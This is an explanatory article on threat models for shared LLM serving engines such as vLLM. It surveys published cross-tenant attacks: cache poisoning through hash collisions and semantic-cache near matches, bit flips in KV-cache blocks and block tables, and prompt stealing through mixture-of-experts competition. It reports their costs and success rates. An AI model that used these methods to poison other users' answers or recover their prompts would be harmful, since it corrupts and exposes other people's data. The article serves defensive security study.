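# Threat models for shared LLM serving: what attackers can do, who the victims are, and what counts as a compromise

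## What do users share when one model serves many of them?

A large language model (LLM) writes its answers one fragment at a time, and each fragment requires a computation over billions of stored numbers on expensive processors. Companies that offer these models over the internet therefore usually run one copy of the model for many customers at once. The software that manages this, called a serving engine, holds the customers' requests in the same memory and the same queue, and often reuses stored results across customers.

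A tenant is a customer or user who shares a service with others who do not trust them. Shared state is anything that one tenant's request can change and another tenant's request can depend on. It makes attacks between tenants possible. Researchers who study these attacks begin with a threat model, which describes the system, the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and what the study excludes. The attacker in these studies is usually a co-tenant, who has an ordinary account on the victim's service and cannot read anyone else's text.

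What such a person could achieve depends on how the engine works. Most of the examples here come from vLLM, the open-source engine that security researchers study most. *Cache Me, Catch You*, by Wu, Ying and colleagues, lists DeepSeek as a vLLM adopter, and xAI and Microsoft Azure as adopters of SGLang, a rival engine with similar features.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through the engine's code as of August 2025. A tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a number. The engine records the arrival time, attaches the user's settings and puts the request in a waiting queue. A scheduler then takes requests from the queue in order of arrival, unless the operator has chosen to rank them by priority.

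The model processes a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In decoding, it produces the rest one at a time, using each new token as the input for the next pass. The delay between sending a request and receiving the first token, called the time to first token, consists mostly of waiting and prefill, and any user can measure it.

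At the centre of both phases is a calculation named attention. For every token, each layer of the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, the layer compares its query *q* with the keys *K* of the tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their values *V*:

Attention(*q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*qK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so the engine stores them in GPU memory instead of recomputing them for every new token. This store is called the KV cache.

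Memory for the KV cache is one of the main things tenants compete for, because the cache is large. In a model with 32 layers, eight sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value, and two bytes per number, each token takes up 128 kibibytes, and a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up about 1.3 gigabytes.

Users also share the GPU. Decoding is slow mainly because the GPU has to load all the model's weights to produce a single token. If it produces a token for fifty requests in the same pass, it loads the weights once for all fifty. vLLM therefore groups requests into batches and, after every step, removes finished requests and adds waiting ones, which is called continuous batching. Each step has a token budget, which the scheduler allocates first to requests already decoding and then to new prompts. According to Gordic, the engine joins all the sequences in a batch end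 to end into one long "super sequence", so tokens from different tenants are in the same arrays. Only position numbers and masks keep each sequence from attending to the others' tokens.

One tenant's load can slow another down even when the two share no text. A very long prompt could take up a whole step and delay everyone else's prefill, so vLLM can split long prompts into chunks and process them over several steps. When memory runs short, the scheduler can also evict a low-priority request, give its part of the cache to others, and recompute that part later.

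### Blocks, keys and block tables

vLLM divides the memory for the KV cache into blocks, each with room for a fixed number of tokens. For a long time the default was 16, and it was still 16 in vLLM version 0.23.0. The current configuration file of vLLM puts it at 64. Security papers generally assume 16, and so does the example below.

A request's blocks need not be next to each other in memory. The engine keeps a block table with one row per active request, which lists where each block of that request's cache is. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) compares this table to the page tables an operating system uses to track its programs' memory, and gives the lookup as a formula. With *B* tokens per block, the token at position *p* (counting from zero) is in the request's logical block ⌊*p*/*B*⌋, at offset *p* mod *B*. If *T* is the request's row in the table, *T*[⌊*p*/*B*⌋] is the number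 of the physical block that holds the token's key and value.

Nothing in this scheme stops two rows from pointing to the same physical block, and that is how requests come to share. The engine only needs a way to recognise that a block it has already computed is the one a new request needs. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a page of the project's documentation, describes the method. Every full block gets a key (a label for lookup, unrelated to the keys in attention), computed as

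*k*ᵢ = *H*(*k*ᵢ₋₁, tokens of block *i*, extras)

where *H* is a hash function, a procedure that turns any input into a short fingerprint, and *k*ᵢ₋₁ is the key of the block before. The extras cover whatever else could make two blocks with equal tokens differ, such as a fingerprint of an image in the prompt. Since each key includes the previous one, it depends on every token from the start of the prompt to the end of its block. Two blocks have the same key only if everything up to that point is identical, barring a collision, in which the hash function gives different inputs the same fingerprint.

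Suppose a company's assistant places the same 32-token instruction before every question. Tenant A asks a question of 10 tokens. Tenant B, a moment later, asks a different one of 20 tokens. With 16 tokens to a block, the two rows of the block table might look like this (the physical block numbers are arbitrary):

| Logical block | Token positions | Tenant A's row | Tenant B's row |
|---|---|---|---|
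| 0 | 0–15 | block 7, computed | block 7, reused |
| 1 | 16–31 | block 3, computed | block 3, reused |
| 2 | 32–47 | block 9, holding 10 tokens | block 12, full |
| 3 | 48–63 | none yet | block 5, holding 4 tokens |

When B's request arrives, the engine computes the keys of its full blocks in order and looks them up. It finds the first two but not the third, because B's question differs from A's, so prefill starts at position 32 and covers 20 tokens instead of 52. If A's request is still running, the engine records that blocks 7 and 3 now have two users and must stay in place.

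The instruction has to match from its first token. If B's version began with a different word, the keys of the first block and every later block would change, so B would reuse nothing even though the other 31 tokens were the same. A's block 9 has no key at first because vLLM caches only full blocks. It gets a key once six tokens of the answer have filled it, so the cache also comes to hold text the model wrote.

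At the new default of 64 tokens, the same two requests would ordinarily share nothing, because a 32-token opening does not fill a block. In July 2026, vLLM (2026) described support for Kimi K3, a model that needs blocks of several thousand tokens for some of its layers. With blocks that large, two requests with nearly identical prompts could reuse none of each other's work. The new design therefore computes keys at a finer interval, called the prefix-match unit, so that a match can end inside a physical block. What two tenants share on a given service now depends on this setting as well as the block size.

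Shared blocks also remain in the cache after the requests that created them end. When A and B have both finished, blocks 7 and 3 go onto a list of free blocks but keep their contents and keys until the engine needs the space. The engine reclaims the least recently used blocks first and, within one request, later blocks before earlier ones, because a prompt's opening is more likely to recur than its ending. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) point out in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* that a popular opening can stay in the cache indefinitely, as a single physical copy that every matching request reads. Their test prompt began with a common instruction of about 103 tokens, which filled six blocks that all requests could share and part of a seventh, where each user's own text began.

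### What sharing saves

This reuse of matching openings is called prefix caching. It shortens prefill but not decoding, so users notice a shorter time to first token. The gain depends on how much of the prompt repeats. With a 2,000-token instruction and a 100-token question, a cache hit on the instruction removes about 95 percent of the prefill work. Many commercial assistants have prompts with roughly these proportions.

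Modular, which makes its own serving engine, says Anthropic's prompt caching cuts cost by up to 90 percent and latency by up to 85 percent for long prompts. Those are upper limits from vendors, and a service whose users' prompts seldom overlap would save much less.

vLLM calls prefix caching "almost a free lunch", on the ground that it leaves the model's outputs unchanged. It was not always so cheap. In the project's older engine the bookkeeping could cost more than it saved when matches were rare, and vLLM left the feature off by default for that reason. It is now on by default, and Wu and colleagues report the same of the commercial services of OpenAI and of Google's Gemini. Tenants of such services use a prefix cache without having asked for one, although whether they share it with strangers depends on how the provider has divided it.

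### Looser matches, and other things in common

A prefix cache misses many chances for reuse because it requires prompts to begin identically. If two users paste the same company handbook into their prompts, one after a greeting and the other after a question, the cache treats the two copies as unrelated. With position-independent reuse, the engine stores the keys and values of a chunk of text and reuses them wherever that chunk appears, whatever text comes before it. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites LMCache as a commercial platform that already does this.

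Unlike prefix caching, this method is approximate. In every layer after the first, a token's key and value depend on both the token and the text before it, so the handbook's stored keys and values partly depend on whatever preceded it when they were first computed. Designers have mostly treated this as a loss of quality, which they repair by recomputing some of the tokens, typically 10 to 20 percent, in the new context.

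A semantic cache stores finished answers with the questions that produced them. It represents each question as an embedding, a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings lie close together. If a new question is close enough to a stored one, the service returns the old answer without running the model. This kind of cache saves the most work per hit and has the loosest matching rule, because questions only need to be similar enough to pass a threshold the operator sets. Wu and colleagues name GPTCache as a typical product and find that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba all offer or recommend the technique. They also describe multimodal caches, which keep the results of preparing an image or other media file so that the engine can skip that step if the same file is sent again.

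Users can share processing capacity as well as stored results. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which certain layers contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. All requests in a batch share the same set of experts. In versions that limit how many tokens an expert accepts per step, one tenant's tokens can take places that another tenant's tokens would have had.

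### Dividing the cache with a salt

An operator can use a cache salt to keep prefix caching without sharing among strangers. The salt is a value sent with a request, and vLLM mixes it into the key of the first block. Each later key includes the one before it, so the salt changes them all, and only requests with the same salt can match. If tenants A and B in the example had different salts, B's lookup would fail at the first block and the engine would compute the instruction a second time.

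Requests with the same salt should form a trust domain, a group that can share state without breaking anyone's security. The operator decides where to draw the boundary. vLLM does not require a salt, and Yamamoto and Matsuura note that without one, sharing extends to all tenants. With salts, reuse within a group stays as fast as before, but each group must compute and store its own copy of text that all groups have in common, so smaller groups lose more of the original saving. The claim in vLLM's documentation that salting provides protection "without compromising performance" is therefore too strong. A salt also affects only cache keys, so tenants with different salts still share batches, queues and physical memory.

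### The parts of a threat model

A threat model starts by describing the system, because an attack on position-independent cache reuse does not apply to a service that matches only prefixes. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, specify a position-independent cache that all users share across sessions.

The attacker's goal comes next, and security engineers usually describe it by the property it would break. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on AI into integrity violations, availability breakdowns and privacy compromises. Its definitions have predictive systems such as classifiers in mind, and they need some adjustment for a model that serves many tenants:

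- Integrity means that others cannot alter the outputs a tenant receives. An answer that changes because of something a stranger submitted is a violation even if it reads perfectly well.
- Confidentiality means that the service does not reveal a tenant's private text to others. NIST prefers the word "privacy" and is mostly concerned with secrets in the training data or the model itself, whereas in shared serving the secret is usually another customer's prompt or answer.
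- Availability means that others cannot deny a tenant timely and reliable service. Long delays count as well as outages.

The same mechanism can threaten more than one of these. Wang and colleagues show that a single wrong entry in the block table exposes the victim's text if the entry is in the attacker's row, and changes the victim's answer if it is in the victim's row.

NIST distinguishes six attacker capabilities, including control of the training data, the model and the source code. An ordinary co-tenant has only the weakest, query access, which lets them send requests and see what comes back. In a shared service, this access is more useful to an attacker than it sounds, because a request also leaves entries in the cache and takes up room in a batch.

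The standard terms for an attacker's knowledge fit shared serving poorly. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the machine-learning system, a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker as one in between. Zhang and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who can experiment on a local copy of the same model, and "black-box" for one who has to practise on a different model. Both of their attackers must know that the service reuses text chunks across users. These labels describe what an attacker knows about the model, but a paper on shared serving also has to specify what the attacker knows about the cache, the salts and the scheduler.

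The last part of a threat model is what it excludes, which is also the easiest part to overlook. Yamamoto and Matsuura exclude leaks of private text, and they assume that an attacker can flip any chosen bit of a cached block, which they say nobody has yet demonstrated. Their results therefore measure how badly answers could go wrong after such a fault. The paper doesn't estimate how likely the fault is, and it gives no evidence either way about whether prompts leak.

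## What does it mean to write to shared state without reading it?

An ordinary tenant cannot open another tenant's cache entries, but every request it sends changes shared state that other tenants' requests may depend on. In this sense every tenant writes to the service, even unintentionally, though far fewer can read from it by learning what others have stored or received.

Wang and colleagues divide attacks on LLM serving into passive ones, which only observe, and active ones. They sort the active ones by target: the request or cache lookup, the stored numbers, or the table that maps requests to memory blocks. Their scheme doesn't cover an attacker who touches none of these but uses up space that others needed. Adding that case gives four ways to write to shared state.

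### Four ways to write

The most ordinary way to write to shared state is to send a request and let the service store the result. In HIJACKKV, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker submits a passage that many people use, and the service may store the passage's keys and values for other users' requests. The attacker influences those keys and values only by choosing the text that comes before the passage.

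Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, give their attacker slightly more power. Their attack, R²ECAP, applies to a service that caches the reasoning behind earlier answers and retrieves the closest matches when a new question arrives. Users who are satisfied with an answer can commit it to the shared store if its text passes an automatic safety check. The attacker can therefore decide which results other people may reuse, but cannot make up keys and values, because everything in the store has to come from the model's normal decoding. In one scenario from Wu and colleagues, the attacker can publish an image on the open web and wait for an automated agent to submit it, instead of sending the request directly.

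A second way to write is to alter values that an honest request has already stored. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026), the attacker can only flip a single bit in a shared block, and cannot read or change the model's weights, the serving code or the prompts. In *CacheTrap* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2025), the attacker also flips one bit, but picks the exact number to corrupt.

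These attackers are tenants who run their own programs on the hardware that hosts the service, whereas a customer of a chat service only sends text. A provider can have thousands of customers who send text and none who can run code on its processors, so readers need to check which kind of tenant a paper's threat model means by "co-tenant".

The attacker can also alter the block table so that a request reads the wrong block, while leaving every stored key and value intact. In BlockJack, an attack of this kind by Wang and colleagues, the attacker can send ordinary requests and cause a memory fault that changes one block number. Wang and colleagues assume that the operating system works correctly and keeps the attacker out of the service's memory, so the attacker can alter the table only through the fault.

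The last way is to use up shared capacity. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) describes an attack on mixture-of-experts models that fills the limited places at the experts the victim's tokens need. A full expert affects only requests in the same batch, so this attack is harder to aim than one that writes a cache entry, which can stay until the engine evicts it.

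### Three ways to read

The most direct way to read the cache is to see the stored keys and values. They are not text, but *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), by Luo, Shao and colleagues, describes several methods of reconstructing a user's input from them. One method needs the cached entries from the model's first layer. Another runs the model on candidate text and compares the results with the stored numbers. A customer who sends requests over the internet never receives these numbers, but someone with access to the storage where a provider keeps cache overflow might see them.

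An attacker might instead see another user's output, though Wang and colleagues explicitly rule this out. Seeing the output matters most for attacks on integrity, because the attacker needs to see the victim's answer to confirm that it changed.

An attacker who cannot read the shared state can still make inferences from the responses to their own requests. Zhu and colleagues assume the attacker sees only the text of those responses, while Wu and colleagues assume the attacker also sees the delay and any error codes. Even without the text, a fast first token suggests that someone has recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

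Writing to shared state can also reveal a victim's information to an attacker who starts with no view of the victim's text. If BlockJack changes the attacker's own row of the block table, the victim's information can appear in the attacker's answer. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) uses competition for experts to recover a victim's prompt.

### What researchers grant and forbid

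The table lists the assumptions of each threat model. The last column mixes things the attacker cannot do with things the attacker does not need.

| Work | Can write through | Can see | Must know | Cannot do, or does not need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (HIJACKKV) | Ordinary requests | Answers to own requests | That users share a position-independent cache | Cannot read or alter the cache, the weights or the victim's text; need not know the exact model, chunk size or cache contents |
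| Zhu and colleagues (R²ECAP) | Ordinary requests, and the choice of which answers to commit | Text of own answers | The system's general design, and the victim's question or its topic | Cannot read, change or delete entries; has no access to weights or internal scores |
| Wu and colleagues | Ordinary requests, and media published on the web | Own answers, delays and error codes | Depends on the attack: for some, the system prompt or the whole input prefix | Has no privileged access; pays normal fees and faces rate limits |
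| Yamamoto and Matsuura | One flipped bit in a shared block | Nothing specified | Where the block is, which they take for granted | Cannot read or alter weights, serving code or prompts |
| Al Nahian and colleagues (CacheTrap) | One flipped bit in a chosen cached value | Nothing specified | The model's architecture, and where the value is in memory | Needs no weights, training data or gradients |
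| Wang and colleagues (BlockJack) | Ordinary requests, and one changed block-table entry | Answers to own requests | Tokeniser, chat template, input format and relevant settings | Cannot see others' prompts, outputs or cache |
| Hayes and colleagues | Every other request in the victim's batch, and the order of the batch | The model's scores for possible next tokens | The target prompt | Needs no weights for the main attack |
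| *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* | Requests in the victim's batch, and the position of both parties' inputs | Results of repeated queries | The model in full | Does not know the victim's prompt at the start |

Zhang, Zhu, Wu and their colleagues assume an attacker who needs little more than a paying customer has, as long as the service shares its cache in the way they describe. Wang and colleagues restrict reading just as much, but their attacker also needs a hardware fault, which most customers cannot cause. Hayes and colleagues need no fault, but their attacker fills the rest of the victim's batch and always puts the victim last. They call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker's inputs will always share a batch with the target. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* also acknowledges that its assumptions are strong, and it leaves to later work how an attacker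 might influence who shares a batch.

The knowledge an attack requires can be as demanding as the actions it requires. One of the attacks by Wu and colleagues requires the victim's full input prefix. They acknowledge that attackers usually lack this, and turn to automated workflows in which the prompts follow a fixed template. Hayes and colleagues search for effective inputs by measuring how the model's scores for the victim's prompt change, so their attacker must either see the victim's output or know the prompt well enough to submit it themselves. Zhu and colleagues test an attacker who knows the exact question, which gives an upper bound, and one who knows only the topic, which is closer to what a stranger could do.

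The attacker's budget also differs between the papers. Zhu and colleagues set no limit on attack queries beyond the rate limits that apply to everyone, while Wu and colleagues count usage fees, rate limits and the cost of computation among the attacker's main difficulties.

### Attackers who already have the cache

Some researchers assume the attacker already has access to the cache. Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, study History Swapping, an attack in which the attacker can read and write cached keys and values but cannot change the weights or the prompt. They suggest the attacker might get this access when a system saves cached prefixes to storage that the attacker can modify, or when it sends keys and values between a protected processor and an unprotected one, where the attacker can intercept them.

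*Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Malicious Token Injection (MTI), which replaces a stored key *k* with *k* + *δ*. The attacker chooses the disturbance *δ*, the layer and the timing. The paper covers access only briefly, mentioning compromised software and misconfigured shared deployments as settings where someone could do this.

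Such an attacker resembles an intruder or a dishonest operator more than a customer. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about what one customer can do to another, but they can still show how sensitive a model is to a damaged cache, which is useful to know whatever caused the damage. An attacker who can read the live cache may also be able to reconstruct the victim's conversation, which would breach confidentiality before any manipulation begins.

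These attacks need different defences. A cache salt does not stop someone who edits the entries directly. A checksum (a short value computed from a block's contents and compared again later) can reveal such an edit. It cannot reveal a harmful entry that the service computed from an attacker's request, because the contents have not changed since the service stored them. A checksum on the blocks also would not detect a changed block table, which leads to the wrong block with its contents intact.

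### Aiming at people one cannot see

An attacker who cannot read other people's requests has to guess what they will send. The obvious targets are texts that many people submit verbatim, such as a company's FAQ, a public document or an application's fixed instructions. Zhang and colleagues build their attack around such texts because later requests are likely to match them, even if the attacker knows nothing about a particular user. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite one provider's traffic records, in which most cache hits came from fixed system prompts.

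Suppose a service handles 5,000 requests while an attacker's entry remains in the cache, and 2 percent of them contain the text that leads to it. The entry then reaches

5,000 × 0.02 = 100 requests,

whoever sent them. The attacker did not choose those hundred and may never learn who they were. Nor does reaching them cost more than reaching one.

With the same figures, an attacker is less likely to reach one chosen person. If that person sends five of the 5,000 requests, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reading the entry, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. A salt also reduces the number of requests that can read the entry. If the 5,000 requests and the popular text are spread evenly across 50 salted groups, the attacker's group sends 100 requests, and two of them read the entry. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an attacker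 who writes blindly is mainly a threat to groups of users who share text.

The texts with the most readers, however, are often the hardest for an attacker to replace. Wu and colleagues point out that frequent legitimate requests keep the honest version in the cache, which can block the attacker's version. The attacker may have to wait until the honest entry is absent. A bit flip avoids this problem because it damages the honest entry where it is.

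### Noninterference in both directions

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a general condition for separating users in 1982, in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can observe. To apply the condition to an LLM service, take a history *h* of everyone's requests, delete those of one party, and compare what the other party would have observed. Let *A* be the attacker and *V* the victim, and let *h* ∖ *A* be the history without the attacker's requests. The two directions are:

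- Integrity: view_V(*h*) = view_V(*h* ∖ *A*). The victim observes the same thing whether or not the attacker was there.
- Confidentiality: view_A(*h*) = view_A(*h* ∖ *V*). The attacker observes the same thing whether or not the victim was there.

Both must hold for every possible history. Since model output is usually partly random, the equals sign must mean that the two views have the same probability distribution, not that every word matches.

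An attacker who writes without reading breaks the integrity condition but not necessarily the confidentiality condition. BlockJack can break either one, depending on whose row the fault changes. Strictly, though, a memory fault is not a request, so deleting the attacker's requests from the history would not remove it. A proof that an engine's cache logic satisfies noninterference would normally assume that memory keeps what the engine put there, so it would not cover bit flips.

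Whether a cache passes the test depends largely on what counts as a view. Suppose two tenants' prompts begin with the same instruction, and a view is only the text of the answer. An exact prefix cache passes because it is designed to leave that text unchanged. Position-independent reuse fails because the stored keys and values depend on text that the victim never sent. A semantic cache also fails whenever it returns an answer generated for another tenant's question.

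If a view also includes timing, the prefix cache fails the test in both directions. The second tenant gets a first token sooner because of the first tenant, and can infer from the short delay that someone has sent the instruction before. Any cache that saves time across tenants fails this version of the test, because the saved time is an effect of one tenant on another. An ordinary shared queue also fails, even without a cache, because one person's long prompt delays everyone behind it. Because the condition now counts such delays, it also covers attacks on availability.

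There is a good case for leaving timing out of the definition for integrity, since few users would call a faster answer corrupted. The case is much weaker for confidentiality, because attackers can time their own requests regardless. A service that leaked information this way would count as safe under a definition that excluded timing.

Even the text-only condition is stricter than it looks. Yamamoto and Matsuura compared answers to the same prompts when only the composition of the batch differed. They introduced no faults, and the model always chose the most likely token. The answers changed for 11 percent of programming problems and 17 percent of borderline medical requests, though none of the changed answers was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the change of batch made 1.5 percent of the answers wrong. When two tokens are almost equally likely, small numerical differences can change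 which one is chosen, and everything after that point may change. The percentages are rough because there was only one comparison per prompt. Still, they show that a harmless request in the same batch can alter an answer, and that a workable integrity condition must tolerate some of these changes.

### A gap in the map of attackers

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, classified 120 studies of the security of LLM services: 52 on attacks, 50 on defences, and 18 that measured or benchmarked something. They distinguish five trust boundaries, which are places where parties who do not trust each other meet:

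- between the client and the service's interface
- between tenants
- inside the prompt, where a developer's instructions meet users' input and retrieved documents
- between customer and provider
- between the provider and its suppliers of data, models and software

Their six classes of attacker are a user who only sends queries, a user who fine-tunes the model, someone who plants content for the model to retrieve, an observer of side channels, the provider or an intermediary, and a supplier. Only the observer crosses the boundary between tenants. Observers time a shared service or watch encrypted traffic, typically to infer other tenants' prompts or responses. None of the six classes covers a tenant who changes what another tenant receives, and none of the 120 studies concerns one.

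Only four of the attack and measurement studies, and one defence, involve the side-channel observer. By comparison, 53 studies, or 44.2 percent, address behavioural integrity, meaning that the model follows its provider's policies and gives the right instructions priority. This category includes jailbreaks and prompt injection. Zhou and colleagues included only a representative sample of that work, so its share of the whole field is probably higher.

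Their search terms partly explain the missing class. To find more studies of attacks between tenants, they used terms such as "KV cache side channel" and "prompt caching", which favour work on timing. But their search ran to June 2026, and the attacks by Wu and colleagues had appeared that February at a conference the search prioritised. Hayes and colleagues had described one tenant changing another's output two years earlier.

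Zhou and colleagues do call for a definition of tenant isolation that does not depend on judging whether content is sensitive. They compare it to constant-time programming, in which a program's running time reveals nothing about its secrets. Timing, again, is the model. Their definition of service integrity comes closer to what an attacker who writes would violate. Leaving aside a second part about billing, it requires that for every request *x*,

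*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

where *S*(*x*) is the distribution of answers the service gives, *M*\*(*x*) is that of the model the customer contracted for, *D* measures the distance between them, and *ε* allows for harmless numerical differences, including those from batching. They have dishonest providers in mind, who might substitute a cheaper model, and they add a separate rule against malicious model files.

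A poisoned cache entry could violate the same inequality even if the provider is honest and runs the right model. The formula omits this possibility because it defines the service's answer as a function of *x* alone. In a shared service, the answer also depends on the state *s* left by other tenants, so the requirement would have to be *D*(*S*(*x*, *s*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ *ε* for every *s* that their requests can produce.

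## How can a cache return an attacker's entry for someone else's request?

Every cache relies on the assumption that a stored result is right for any new request that produces the same key. An attacker who can make two different requests produce the same key can exploit this without reading or editing anyone's data. They send a request of their own, the service stores the result, and another user's later request retrieves it.

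In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu and colleagues looked for such failures in ten serving frameworks. They describe a cache lookup in two steps:

*k* = *H*(*S*(*d*, *m*), *id*)

*v* = *F*(*R*(*k*, *K*), *V*)

In the first step, *S* serialises the request's data *d* and any metadata *m* (such as an image's width and height) into a string of bytes. *H* computes a key from that string and an optional tenant identifier *id*. In the second step, *R* searches the stored keys *K* for a match, and *F* fetches the matching result from the stored values *V*. In a prefix or multimodal cache, *H* is a hash function and *R* looks for an identical key. In a semantic cache, *H* is an embedding model and *R* accepts any key that is similar enough.

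### Four rules for a safe lookup

Wu and colleagues derive four rules from these formulas, and each of their attacks breaks at least one.

- **Sound serialisation:** if two inputs produce the same bytes, they must mean the same thing. vLLM broke this rule by leaving out metadata such as an image's dimensions, so two different images could have the same key.
- **Separate namespaces:** different tenants must have different keys, even for the same input. A service that leaves out *id* breaks this rule, and the other failures can then cross from one tenant to another.
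- **Collision-resistant hashing:** different byte strings must have a negligible chance of sharing a key. Five of the seven engines with a prefix cache broke this rule by using fast hash functions that were never meant to withstand deliberate attack.
- **Safe retrieval:** the cache may return a value only if the match, exact or approximate, respects the other rules. Attacks on semantic caches break this one.

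The attacker in their threat model wants to deceive other users or mislead an automated system. For example, Wu and colleagues showed that collisions could make automated reviewers of code and images miss material they should have flagged.

A limited budget and competition from honest users' requests constrain this attacker. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the planted text must also be persuasive enough to influence its reader.

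The experiments measure the costs, which are tiny, but hardly test persuasiveness. The researchers searched the outputs for keywords and had GPT-5 judge whether they might disturb a customer, but did not try them on people. They also acknowledge as a limitation that they assumed an attacker who can send unrestricted queries, although their threat model gives the attacker a limited budget.

### Collisions in the prefix cache

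vLLM used to compute its prefix-cache keys with Python's built-in hash function. The first block has no earlier key to build on, so vLLM used Python's empty value, None, in its place. As NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, explains, Python 3.12 made the hash of None a predictable constant. Anyone who knew a prompt in use could then work out its keys at home and search for a different text with the same ones.

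Wu and colleagues tried this on vLLM 0.6.4, running on their own machine, with a system prompt modelled on the one xAI published for Grok. The search took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost roughly five cents. They report a cache-hit rate of 100 percent, and the planted instruction changed the model's later answers.

A collision of this kind also corrupts later blocks. After the victim's request reuses the attacker's block, the model computes the rest of the prompt as if it followed the attacker's text, and the engine stores the resulting blocks under the keys for the victim's actual text.

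The 100 percent figure does not show how often the attack would succeed on a busy service, because the experiment did not measure how often an attacker could get an entry into the cache before the honest one. Once the two keys are equal, an exact lookup cannot distinguish them, so a hit is certain while the attacker's entry is in the cache. Wu and colleagues give a reason to think an attacker could get there first. They found that Grok, OpenAI, Kimi and Qwen put the date in the system prompts of their chat platforms, so the text changes each day and at first has no honest entry.

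OSV's *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, gives a low severity score of 2.6 out of 10 because the attack is hard to carry out, does limited harm to integrity, and does none to confidentiality or availability. MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), the entry in the international catalogue of such flaws, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation. Because the score applies to the software in general, a company whose assistant places trades or approves payments would have more to lose from a changed answer than the score suggests.

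### When near matches are intended

A semantic cache is easier to attack because the attacker's question does not need the same key as the victim's. The attacker sends a question similar enough to match the victim's, with extra text that leads the model to give the attacker's answer. The service then caches that answer and returns it to people who ask the question without the extra text.

Wu and colleagues tested this on GPTCache, the best-known open-source semantic cache, at its default similarity threshold of 0.8. The victims were 100 customers asking to cancel a subscription, and the poisoned answers recommended a competitor. The researchers report in their introduction that 75 percent of requests hit a poisoned entry, but their detailed results show an average of 66 percent and a best case of 72 percent, reached with more than 500 poisoned entries. Writing 500 entries would cost about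 75 cents. However, each run filled the cache with either legitimate or poisoned entries, so the attack wasn't tested on a cache containing both.

The attack needed fewer entries when the service retrieved documents and added them to each question before the lookup. Because similar questions retrieve similar documents, the average similarity rose from about 0.77 to 0.83, and 100 poisoned entries were as effective as 500 had been without retrieval. The documents also partly countered the attack, reducing the share of hits that delivered a poisoned answer to 92 percent.

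### Is the weakness inherent?

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) argues that no choice of embedding model will remove the problem. In a secure hash function, changing one bit of the input should flip each bit of the output with a probability of one half (the avalanche effect), so an attacker cannot approach a collision by small steps. A semantic cache needs the opposite property, locality, so that a reworded question has nearly the same key as the original. Making a cache recognise more rewordings also leaves more room for false matches.

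They support the argument with a lower bound on the share of hits that are wrong. Take one stored answer. Let *h* be the probability that a new question matches it, and *g* the probability that it is a good answer to a new question. Then

Pr[wrong | hit] ≥ 1 − *g* / *h*

The bound holds because correct hits cannot outnumber the questions for which the answer is correct. If an answer suits 2 percent of questions but the cache returns it for 5 percent, at least 60 percent of its hits must be wrong. If the cache returns it for 2 percent or fewer, the bound is zero or negative, so every hit could be correct. The result therefore shows that a cache must make mistakes when it returns an answer for more questions than the answer suits, but not that a cache that stays within that limit can be attacked.

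There is also a gap in the comparison with hashing. Two questions that share a key do no harm if the same answer suits both, so a perfect matcher, one that grouped questions by their correct answers, would have locality without any dangerous collisions. The difficulty is that embeddings are not perfect matchers. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, put this in terms of information. Let *X* be the full text of the stored question, the new question and the stored answer, let *Z* be the embeddings of the two questions, and let *Y* record whether the answer is valid for the new question. Then

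*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *I*(*Y*; *X*) − *I*(*Y*; *X* | *Z*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The last term is what the text reveals about validity and the embeddings have lost. If it is above zero, no rule that looks only at the embeddings can recover it, however clever the rule. Adding a condition to a question, for example, can change the right answer while hardly moving the embedding.

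The loss appears to be large even without an attacker. Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed three collections of real prompts through one embedding model at a threshold of 0.90, and only 15.8, 14.2 and 53.3 percent of the hits were valid.

### Tests on GPTCache and the cloud services

In CacheAttack, an attack built by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the attacker knows neither the service's embedding model nor its threshold. The attacker develops the attack on a public embedding model and uses response times to tell whether the real cache has matched. With 50 ordinary questions as targets, the two versions of the attack produced matches in 83.1 and 86.9 percent of cases on GPTCache. On semantic caches built with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, the rates ranged from 78.2 to 88.3 percent. The match rate was 92 percent or more when the attacker's embedding model was the same as the target's,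 but fell to between 50 and 87 percent when the two differed.

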